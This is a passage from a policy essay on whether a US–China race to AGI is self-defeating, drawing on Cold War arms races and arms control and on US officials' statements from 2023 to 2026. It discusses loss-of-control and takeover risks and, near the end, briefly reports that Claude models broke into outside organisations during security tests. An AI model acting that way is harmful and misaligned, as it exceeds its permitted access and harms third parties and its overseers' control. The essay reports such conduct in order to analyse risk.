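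The power to shut down a data centre is still less dangerous than command of an AGI, because that power can't replace an army or run a police state. It would become dangerous if officials enforced the ban on everyone else while continuing a secret project of their own. Foreign inspectors would have a strong interest in finding such a project, so an agreement with China could also help protect Americans from their own government.

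## What Cold War arms races and arms control show

The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for more than forty years, and from the 1960s onwards they also agreed to limit some of their weapons. Critics of racing to AGI use this history to argue that a state's own weapons can make it less safe, and that rivals who distrust each other can still hold back out of self-interest. There are good examples of both, but the Soviet Union secretly and massively violated one of the most promising agreements.

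### Offence, defence and the fear of being cheated

A security dilemma arises when one state's precautions alarm another. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that how severe the dilemma is at a given time depends mainly on two conditions. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The second is whether a state can tell its rival's offensive weapons from defensive ones.

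If defence has the advantage, a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with less than a dollar of its own, so a build-up soon peters out. If offence has the advantage, both keep building, and in a crisis each wants to strike first. Being able to tell weapons apart helps because a peaceful state can then buy fortresses instead of tanks, and its neighbours can see that it has. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds:

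| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States can't tell offensive arms from defensive ones** | Arms races are likely, and crises easily become wars | States alarm each other, but only moderately |
| **States can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, but aggression may still pay | Peaceful states have little to fear |

Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to the worst of these worlds, largely because governments mistakenly expected a quick victory for whoever attacked first. Trenches and machine guns actually gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. A race to AGI could be dangerous in the same way if states believe AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage, even if it would not.

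Nuclear weapons reversed the usual meanings of offence and defence. Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on the threat of retaliation to deter an attack. Missiles that could only destroy cities were in effect defensive, because firing them first would be suicidal. But shielding a country's own cities was offensive, because it might let that country attack without fear of retaliation. Missiles on submarines were especially reassuring because they were of little use against the other side's submarines, so each country could build more without threatening the other's deterrent.

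If those who favour racing are right about AGI, it belongs in the worst of Jervis's worlds. It would give the attacker an enormous advantage, and a data centre used to design medicines might look just like one used to prepare to disarm a rival. Restraint would then be most valuable where Jervis expects it to be hardest.

Jervis also stresses how much a state would lose if its rival cheated. A state that could not survive being cheated will react to the first ambiguous sign, rather than wait for clear evidence as a less vulnerable state can.

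Even a government that could safely wait may overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. The memo therefore favoured building, without mentioning that both countries could choose not to. Arguments for racing to AGI often leave out the same option by comparing only an American victory with a Chinese one.

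### Whether arms races end in war

Political scientists have tried to measure the danger of arms races by counting how many disputes between states became wars. Miller (2025) reviews this work and adds an analysis of newer data. Michael Wallace began the debate in 1979 when he found a very strong connection between arms races and war, but Paul Diehl could not reproduce it. Much of Wallace's result came from the two world wars, which he had counted as many separate conflicts between pairs of countries. Susan Sample later tried several definitions of a dispute and an arms race, and found a weaker but still clear connection.

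| Analysis | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

The difference in Diehl's figures could easily be due to chance. Miller wrote his analysis for students and warns against relying uncritically on his measure of military build-ups, but his result is close to Sample's. Both found that a dispute was roughly three times as likely to become a war if an arms race came before it, though about three-quarters or more of the disputes that followed arms races did not become wars.

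Studies that examine only disputes can make arms races look more dangerous than they are, because they miss any arms race that deterred two countries from having a dispute at all. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and they found no sign that arms races deterred either. Katzke and Futerman cite this study as evidence that arms races can cause conflict.

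Hostility might cause both the weapons and the wars. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* takes this view and cites the Cold War as proof that an arms race need not end in war. Gibler and colleagues tried to account for such hostility by modeling disputes and wars as separate steps, and still found a link between arms races and war. But they studied conventional arms races, and there has been only one nuclear race between superpowers, which is too few to support much statistical inference.

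A newer study, Benmelech and Monteiro's *Military Spending and War* (2025), points the other way. It examined 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher military spending did not make conflict more likely in the short run and made it slightly less likely later. A 12% rise in spending reduced the chance of conflict ten years on by 2% of its average level, from about 26% to 25.5%. The reduction was 3.6% in democracies, but in autocracies the chance of conflict rose by 0.8%. However, most of these conflicts were civil wars, and a country can spend more without being in an arms race. The study found no clear effect either way on direct conflict between pairs of states.

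These figures don't show whether a state was wrong to arm. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) argues that a state facing a real threat may be right to build weapons even if they provoke a war, because it would be worse off without them. A race is dangerous, in his view, when a state's build-up doesn't suit its situation and leaves it less secure than some other policy would. Glaser looked at German, Japanese and American naval build-ups, the German army before 1914 and the American nuclear arsenal. According to a review by Thomas Pankratz for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, he concluded that nearly all the states had armed against their own interests. Pankratz objected that the analysis assumes great powers of similar strength, which did not exist at the time. China's rise has since weakened that objection.

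### From the Baruch Plan to Cuba

The first attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto.

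Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop work on the bomb while the United States still had one. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, describes the American aim at the time as keeping the nuclear monopoly until international controls had eliminated other countries' programmes. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first one four years later. An agreement about AGI would avoid part of this problem if the United States and China made it before either had AGI. But the United States would still have far more computing power, and China might see a halt as a way to preserve that lead.

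The Soviet test led to a dispute in Washington about the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government against a crash programme to build one. All eight members present agreed, and most thought the United States should never build one. Two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. These two thought that the United States could probably detect a foreign test without inspectors, and that its atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a country that broke the pledge.

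According to Jervis, opponents of the crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". President Truman sided with the supporters on 31 January 1950. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, with about 700 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and one comparable to the American design in November 1955. The American lead had lasted three years at most, and each country now faced an enemy with much more destructive weapons.

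Restraint might not have prevented this. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to pursue one, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in 1976 that the United States could safely have waited and caught up if the Soviet Union went ahead. If he was right, offering restraint would have carried little risk even if Stalin had cheated. Advocates of racing to AGI think the loser would have no such chance to catch up.

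The next competition was over missiles. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that Soviet factories were making them "like sausages". He hoped to use the apparent lead to win concessions over Germany, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*. The Soviet Union actually had only a handful, but the boast helped persuade Americans that they were behind, and by 1962 they had built many more than the Soviet Union had.

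Khrushchev then secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up the difference. The United States discovered them in October 1962 and blockaded the island. President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. AI Frontiers uses this estimate to argue that the nuclear race brought the United States closer to destruction than ever before. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles after the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

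In the Cuban missile crisis, an arms race endangered the state that was winning it. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and this lead helped to cause the crisis. Cuba's fear of invasion and the dispute over Berlin also contributed, and the crisis might have happened in some form without the American lead. Rendall and colleagues cite the crisis as evidence that a state may risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The missiles in Cuba would not have given the Soviet Union such an advantage, so the United States took that risk over something less.

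### Multiple warheads and vulnerable silos

The clearest Cold War example of a self-defeating advantage is the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile send warheads to several different targets. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all of them destroys about 800 silos, leaving its enemy with 200 missiles and itself with none. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo using 667 missiles. It destroys about 960 silos and has 333 missiles left against its enemy's 40, so both countries have a reason to strike first.

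The United States began to deploy MIRVs in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union followed about five years later. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so once the Soviet Union had mastered the technology, it could threaten most of the 1,000 American Minuteman silos. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 new missiles among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada so that the Soviet Union wouldn't know where to aim. The United States never built the shelters, and eventually put 50 of the missiles in old Minuteman silos. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of MIRVs more carefully.

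*The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason 2016) collects two conflicting accounts of the decision. Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argue that MIRVs led to an expensive arms race and undermined arms control, and that a limit in the late 1960s or early 1970s would have made the rivalry much less dangerous. They think the Soviet Union built MIRVs mainly to match the United States, which suggests that American restraint could have made a difference.

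Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long explain that American leaders rejected restraint because they feared that, without MIRVs, the nuclear balance would seem to tilt towards Moscow, which might alarm allies and encourage Soviet threats. They also thought accurate warheads would be useful in a war, because they could destroy Soviet missiles before launch. Although its silos were vulnerable, the United States still had bombers and submarines. So MIRVs made one part of the American arsenal less safe, but it is harder to show that they made the country less safe.

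The two governments discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970, when the United States had tested them and the Soviet Union had not. The Americans proposed to ban testing and deployment, with inspections inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production but allow testing, which would have let it catch up. Each proposal favored the side that made it, and the talks moved on to other weapons.

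### A treaty against missile defences

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two missile-defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they cut the limit to one site per country. The reasoning matched Jervis's argument that missile defences around one country's cities threaten the other's deterrent.

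Both governments also had more ordinary motives. In the United States, missile defence was expensive and unpopular, and the Senate came within one vote of stopping it in 1969. A review in South Asian Voices attributes the Soviet decision to join the talks largely to the missile build-up of the 1960s, which had ended Soviet inferiority. Soviet leaders were also growing more uneasy about American MIRVs and missile defences. If states limit weapons more readily as equals, China may be reluctant to accept limits on AI while the United States has far more chips.

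The historian John Maurer, in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), argues that Nixon and Kissinger used the negotiations to gain an advantage rather than to stabilise the nuclear balance. A second agreement in 1972 froze the number of long-range missile launchers, which the Soviet Union was adding quickly and the United States was not. It left the Americans free to improve accuracy and add warheads, where they were ahead. On Maurer's account, two governments can agree on limits without trusting each other or even wanting the same thing. But the competition moves to whatever the agreement leaves out. If the United States and China limited only the size of their data centres, for example, each would try harder to get more out of the chips it had.

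The ABM Treaty survived a serious violation. Missile defences needed enormous radars that took years to build, and in 1983 American satellites found one in a forbidden location near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and agreed to dismantle it. One radar could not protect the country, so the United States could spend six years protesting without much danger, but states might not have that long to respond to an illegal AGI project.

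In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build defences against countries with smaller arsenals. Jervis had pointed out that leaders cannot bind their successors. A state considering an agreement on AGI would have to ask how its own position would change if the other side withdrew after ten years.

### The ban on biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His advisers doubted that the weapons would be much use in battle, since they act slowly and can spread back to the side that uses them. The United States could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons, and American research might help poorer countries acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Giving up biological weapons therefore looked like a gain for American security. Nixon's decision led to the Biological Weapons Convention,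 which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked on weapons such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

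Both supporters and opponents of racing can use this case. The United States lost little by keeping its promise, because it had other ways to deter an attack. Nixon's decision was therefore arguably good for the country even though the Soviet Union cheated. But if AGI would give a decisive advantage, the victim of similar cheating could lose everything. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. An agreement without inspections may therefore fail even when each government would keep it if it could see what the other was doing.

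The programme also weakens the hope that states will avoid a technology because it endangers them. Soviet leaders knew that germs could escape, yet they continued for more than a decade after an anthrax leak killed their own citizens. Such a leak is a much smaller danger than an uncontrollable superintelligence, and they may have thought they could contain the next one. A government might likewise think it could contain AI.

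### Whether competition helped to end the Cold War

The main historical argument for racing is that the United States competed hard in the 1980s and won. President Reagan increased military spending and in 1983 announced research into a large missile-defence system. On this view, Soviet leaders saw that they couldn't afford to keep up, which pushed them towards reform and concessions.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gives the argument some support. In 1983 the United States began deploying missiles in Western Europe in response to new Soviet ones, and the Soviet Union walked out of negotiations. Four years later the two countries agreed to eliminate this whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States destroyed 846. Soviet leaders would have had less reason to agree without the American deployment.

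But military spending had been a heavy burden on the Soviet economy long before Reagan took office, and Mikhail Gorbachev had his own reasons for reform. The policy was also risky. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but that doesn't show how likely one was. The superpowers could bargain with their missiles and then destroy them, whereas a government could never be sure that its rival had deleted every copy of a finished AGI.

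Other writers doubt that the superpowers were mainly reacting to each other. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, rivals do respond to each other's weapons, but each country's strategic culture better explains what it builds. If so, American restraint might have little influence on China, but American racing might also provoke China less than critics fear. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, argues that arms control has repeatedly fallen short of what US officials expected, and that Russia and China now have goals too opposed to America's for a useful agreement. But the Soviet Union's goals were hardly closer to America's in 1972, when the two countries signed arms control agreements, so opposed goals alone don't rule out a useful agreement.

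### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Cold War resembles an AI race in important ways. Two rivals each feared what the other might do with a new technology, often misjudged who was ahead, and seldom kept a lead for long. They also limited some weapons while remaining enemies, but several differences affect whether governments racing to AGI could do the same.

A superintelligence would act on its own, unlike a bomb. During the Cold War, a government could believe that more weapons made it safer, because it expected to keep control of them. A government that expected to lose control of an AGI would have a reason for restraint that was much weaker in the nuclear case.

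Nuclear competition also had a natural stopping point. Once a country was sure it could retaliate, more weapons added little to its safety, and both superpowers could have that assurance at the same time. If a superintelligence could overcome every defence, two governments couldn't both be safe in the same way.

Restricting AI could deprive people of cures and jobs, which the superpowers' limits on missile defences did not. According to Katzke and Futerman, inspections have worked best for weapons that are easy to distinguish from civilian technology and that the economy doesn't depend on. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, but AGI probably would not. Nuclear energy also has civilian uses, but inspectors can distinguish them from weapons work partly by measuring uranium enrichment. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while bombs generally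 need about 90%. Nobody has found a comparable measure for distinguishing useful AI from dangerous AI.

Private companies are also leading the development of AI. Truman could decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb because the government controlled the work and was the only customer. American companies could reach AGI without a president deciding to race, and they earn money from each step towards it. A government that wanted to hold back would have to stop them, and foreign governments might not believe it had done so.

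AI is also harder to count than missiles. The superpowers faced a smaller version of this problem with MIRVs, multiple warheads carried on a single missile, because satellites could detect a silo but not the number of warheads on the missile inside. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, they agreed to count every missile of a type that either country had tested with MIRVs as if it carried them. A similar rule for AI would treat any sufficiently large data centre as if it were being used to build AGI. That would make cheating harder, but it would also restrict many data centres used for other purposes.

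## What US officials and security analysts have said about racing, 2023 to 2026

American officials often talk about an AI race with China, but they have used the phrase for three different aims. The first is to lead in AI generally, with the best chips, the most widely used models and the quickest military adoption. The second is to reach AGI before anyone else. The third is to make sure that nobody, including an American company, builds an AGI that people can't control. A country can lead in AI generally without trying to reach AGI first. If the critics of racing are right, trying to reach AGI first makes an uncontrolled AGI more likely.

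### Kissinger and Allison on arms control

In October 2023, Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that unconstrained AI could be catastrophic for the United States as well as the rest of the world. Only the United States and China could then train the most advanced models, so the two governments had a short time to set rules on their own. Kissinger and Allison wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to tell each other privately how they judged the risks, and to appoint American and Chinese scientists to advise them. They thought restraints had to come before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts expected within five years.

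They did not propose that either country give up AGI. They compared calls for a pause or a ban to failed nuclear proposals, and wrote that no great power had ever forgone a technology it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

Kissinger himself helped negotiate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which is at least a partial exception to that pattern, since each superpower gave up most of a defence it feared in the other's hands.

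The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raised a more practical difficulty. The United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, so it would have to persuade Beijing to help build one system of control while enforcing another against China. A year later, Allison (2024) still recommended nuclear history as a guide for people without confident answers about AI.

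### The 2024 memorandum and the proposed Manhattan Project

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) set three objectives for the government: to lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security, and to build an international framework for governing AI. Reaching AGI first was not one of the objectives. Most of the early instructions concerned general leadership, such as attracting foreign experts and building more computing facilities. The memorandum also told intelligence agencies and other departments to identify how foreign states might disrupt the AI supply chain and to reduce that risk.

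The administration treated loss of control mainly as something to test for. The AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, was to test leading models before release for several dangers, including "system autonomy". Companies took part voluntarily, so a company could still go ahead with a model that did badly.

The clearest official call to reach AGI first came a month later. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission, which advises Congress but can't make policy, wanted Congress to fund the programme and allow long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges manufacturers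 to fill those orders before others.

The commission offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI. It found that China was investing heavily in AI with mixed success, and that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and models. In its annual report of nearly 800 pages, the commission mentioned AGI only where it recommended racing for it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told reporters that China was racing towards AGI, but nothing in the report supported his claim. The commission did show that China wanted to lead in AI, batteries, biotechnology and quantum technology, which is evidence of a contest for general leadership in technology.

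The commission's definition of AGI was also confused. It described AI that is "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then added that the same AI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part describes AGI and the second comes close to describing superintelligence, so Congress could not have told which one it was supposed to fund.

Tegmark (2024) replied the next day, in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, that the project would itself threaten American national security, partly because AGI could improve itself at a terrifying speed. He wanted the United States to strengthen its industry, medicine and defence with what he calls Tool AI, and so pursue general leadership without AGI.

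Tegmark also accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable. That accusation goes too far. Experts disagree about whether people could control AGI, and the commission's recommendation did not mention the question, which was a serious omission in a proposal to build AGI as fast as possible.

### How officials described the race in 2025

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which treats AGI as plausible but uncertain. They warned that AGI might:

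1. give one country a sudden advantage through a "wonder weapon";
2. shift the balance of power by changing economies, societies and armed forces;
3. help people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction;
4. act as an independent agent in world affairs;
5. make the world less stable, both before and after it arrives.

The prospect of a wonder weapon gives a government the strongest reason to want AGI first. But racing to build one would leave less time to prevent AI from acting independently, and could frighten other countries. An official who took all five problems seriously would therefore have reasons both to hurry and to slow down.

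Eric Schmidt, who had chaired a national commission on AI and security, rejected the Manhattan Project idea the next month. In the paper that introduced MAIM, he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued that China would not simply accept such a project and might sabotage it. They still wanted the United States to compete in AI.

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan opens with a race for "global dominance" in AI, meaning a race to have the largest AI industry and set the standards that other countries follow. It does not set a goal of reaching AGI first. It proposes faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of chip controls. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's pledge to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" as an example of the growing talk of a race.

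It also supports research into understanding and controlling AI, partly on the ground that armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. This concern is narrower than the fear of a superintelligence escaping, but some of the same research would help with both.

In November 2025 Trump made his own comparison with the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research at government laboratories. That purpose is very different from what the commission had proposed.

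Congress began to treat AGI as a subject in its own right in 2025. At a June hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy official, said the United States had to win the commercial and military AI race, but warned that a separate race to superintelligence could end in loss of control. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether loss of control by any country, including the United States, could leave the world facing an independent AGI.

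In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced AI to the Energy Department for tests, including tests for loss of control. The defence authorisation law that Trump signed in December required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, whose work includes examining the path to AGI, rivals' progress and ways of keeping people in control. The law requires the Pentagon to study and prepare for AGI, but not to build it before rivals do.

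### Trump's remarks in 2026

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower development, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". He granted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and said people were warning of "things that won't happen". He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

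Racing makes sense only if the winner can control its AI. Trump accepts that AI will give its owner an enormous advantage, which makes racing attractive, but rejects the premise that the winner may be unable to control it, which makes racing self-defeating.

Trump went further the next day. According to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026), he posted that AI taking over the world or destroying humanity was a hoax, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Yet he took credit for having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, so he didn't oppose every government restriction on AI.

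Much of the industry Trump wanted to protect disagreed with him. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had supported Amodei over the weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asking for the government's help with international coordination. Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would want regulation that could bankrupt them. They may want it because rules binding every company would let each slow down without falling behind the others, though established companies can also gain from rules that keep out newcomers.

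Basu (2026) argues in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump is enthusiastic about AI because its story suits him, with a race that America is winning, huge construction projects and a booming stock market. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has blamed the alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. If officials think the people warning them are political opponents, better technical evidence may do little to persuade them.

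Trump's position became less absolute over the following weeks. At the end of September he met the heads of the main AI companies and said they had signed a voluntary accord. The accord would let them "effectively self-police" the technology, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. The Associated Press describes Jay Clayton as its leader, but *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) says that Clayton and Ferguson lead it together.

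The force's name is misleading because Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. When he says the force will keep America ahead in "Super Intelligence", he is promising leadership in AI generally, not necessarily AI that far exceeds people. But a Chinese official who took the words literally could reasonably conclude that the American president had put his intelligence chief in charge of a race to superintelligence.

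In November, days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, *60 Minutes* asked Trump whether the United States should accept AI's risks to keep its lead over China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he called the dangers manageable. He said he did not mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, as long as they did not leave the United States a distant second to China. He gave no details. The election might partly explain this change, since AI had been a campaign issue and Trump would soon need Democratic votes to pass anything.

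On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News outlets differ on what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) gives the wording as "robust regulations".

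The difference between the two readings matters for mutual restraint. Opposition to "robust" regulation would mostly concern American law, while opposition to "globalist" regulation would rule out a powerful international agency but perhaps not a bargain that two presidents each enforced at home. The second reading fits earlier American policy. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. But in Shenzhen Trump also said he opposed "anything to control and stifle" AI, which could cover almost any agreement to hold back.

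His government was still trying to slow China down. Days before the speech, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard.

### Calls for a ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the precursor traits would cover AI that already exists. But if Tegmark is right about how fast a superintelligence could improve itself, a ban on finished superintelligence alone would come too late, so the drafters had to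 draw the line earlier.

In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Its drafters would struggle, as supporters of MAIM do, to decide how much AI research to let AI do. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again asked for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

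Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so Congress may consider these ideas more seriously. Passing a ban would be harder, because it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, and many Democrats also want the United States to stay ahead of China.

Some former security officials also support a halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

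Their signatures show that people with long experience of military and intelligence matters can take the danger seriously. The statement doesn't address what one country should do if another refuses to stop, so signing it doesn't mean that Mullen or Rice would want the United States to stop by itself. It also doesn't cover AGI that falls short of superintelligence.

Other officials have opposed even a short pause. When researchers proposed a six-month pause in 2023, John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, answered that America's potential adversaries would not stop. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, took the danger more seriously but did not call for a halt. He told Axios in January 2025, just before leaving office, that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed.

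### Why the argument has persuaded few officials

The most common reason given for racing is China. In May 2025 a New York Times columnist asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether China would pause too or whether Americans would end up under the power of Chinese AI. His answer leaves open a pause that China joins. Katzke and Futerman could accept most of it, since they also think a state should race if its rival is racing. They differ from officials like Vance mainly in how confident they are that each side could check on the other.

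Trump's objection is harder to answer, because he denies that AI could take over. Even an agreement with perfect inspections would offer him little, since he sees no great danger for it to prevent. He might change his mind after a serious accident. The Associated Press linked the September controversy to a series of hacks by AI agents, which had made the danger easier to imagine than any theoretical argument could. But officials could also grow complacent if people kept containing such accidents.

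Others think they can learn from testing when to stop. In their view, a government could build a very powerful AI in a closed laboratory and study it before anyone used it. If the AI proved dangerous, the government would have solid evidence for deciding which treaties it needed and where to draw red lines. It would also know what a rival might soon have. This approach is sensible for many technologies, and anyone who believes in it can race to build AGI without intending to release it recklessly.

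The Claude incidents weaken this case considerably, because the models broke into outside organisations during security tests. A rival that learned of the laboratory would also have little reason to wait for the test results, since an AI that passed would threaten the rival more than one that failed.

Some opponents of AI regulation also argue that if campaigners convince the government that AI will decide the future of humanity, it will take over the technology and develop it for the armed forces, as it has done with other powerful inventions, rather than shut it down. For example, Albert Einstein signed a letter in 1939 warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the warning helped start the American programme.

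In Roussel and colleagues' model, a warning about AI's power can make racing more attractive to an official unless it also makes the official more afraid of losing control. With equal rivals and the settings used earlier, a joint pause holds if the cost of losing control, *C*, is at least 0.8 when the winner's advantage is 0.7, or at least 1.6 when the winner gets everything. An official who puts the winner's advantage at 0.7 and *C* at 1 would keep a pause. If a briefing then convinced the official that the winner would get everything, but left *C* at 1, the official would break the pause.

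The commission's proposal seems to fit this pattern, because it took up the idea that AGI matters enormously and left out the danger. But keeping quiet would hardly help now. AI companies advertise the power of their models to investors and governments every day, and Trump already believes that whoever wins AI wins. Researchers who tell him about loss of control aren't giving him a new reason to race. The objection applies more to officials who still think of AI as ordinary software. Telling them that racing is self-defeating could be worse than making no argument if they remember only that AGI matters enormously.

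### How opinion divides, and what remains secret

The White House wants to win the AI race and expects to manage the risks as it goes. A small group in Congress, supported by a few former officials, wants to ban superintelligence. Many security analysts want the United States to keep developing AI but doubt that a sprint to AGI would make the country safer. They suggest tests, better defences or talks with China.

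Contributors to the collection edited by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether speed is dangerous, but the editors report broad agreement that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. An analyst can doubt traditional arms control and still think racing is a mistake. No public survey shows how many officials hold each view, and the most prominent statements may not be typical.

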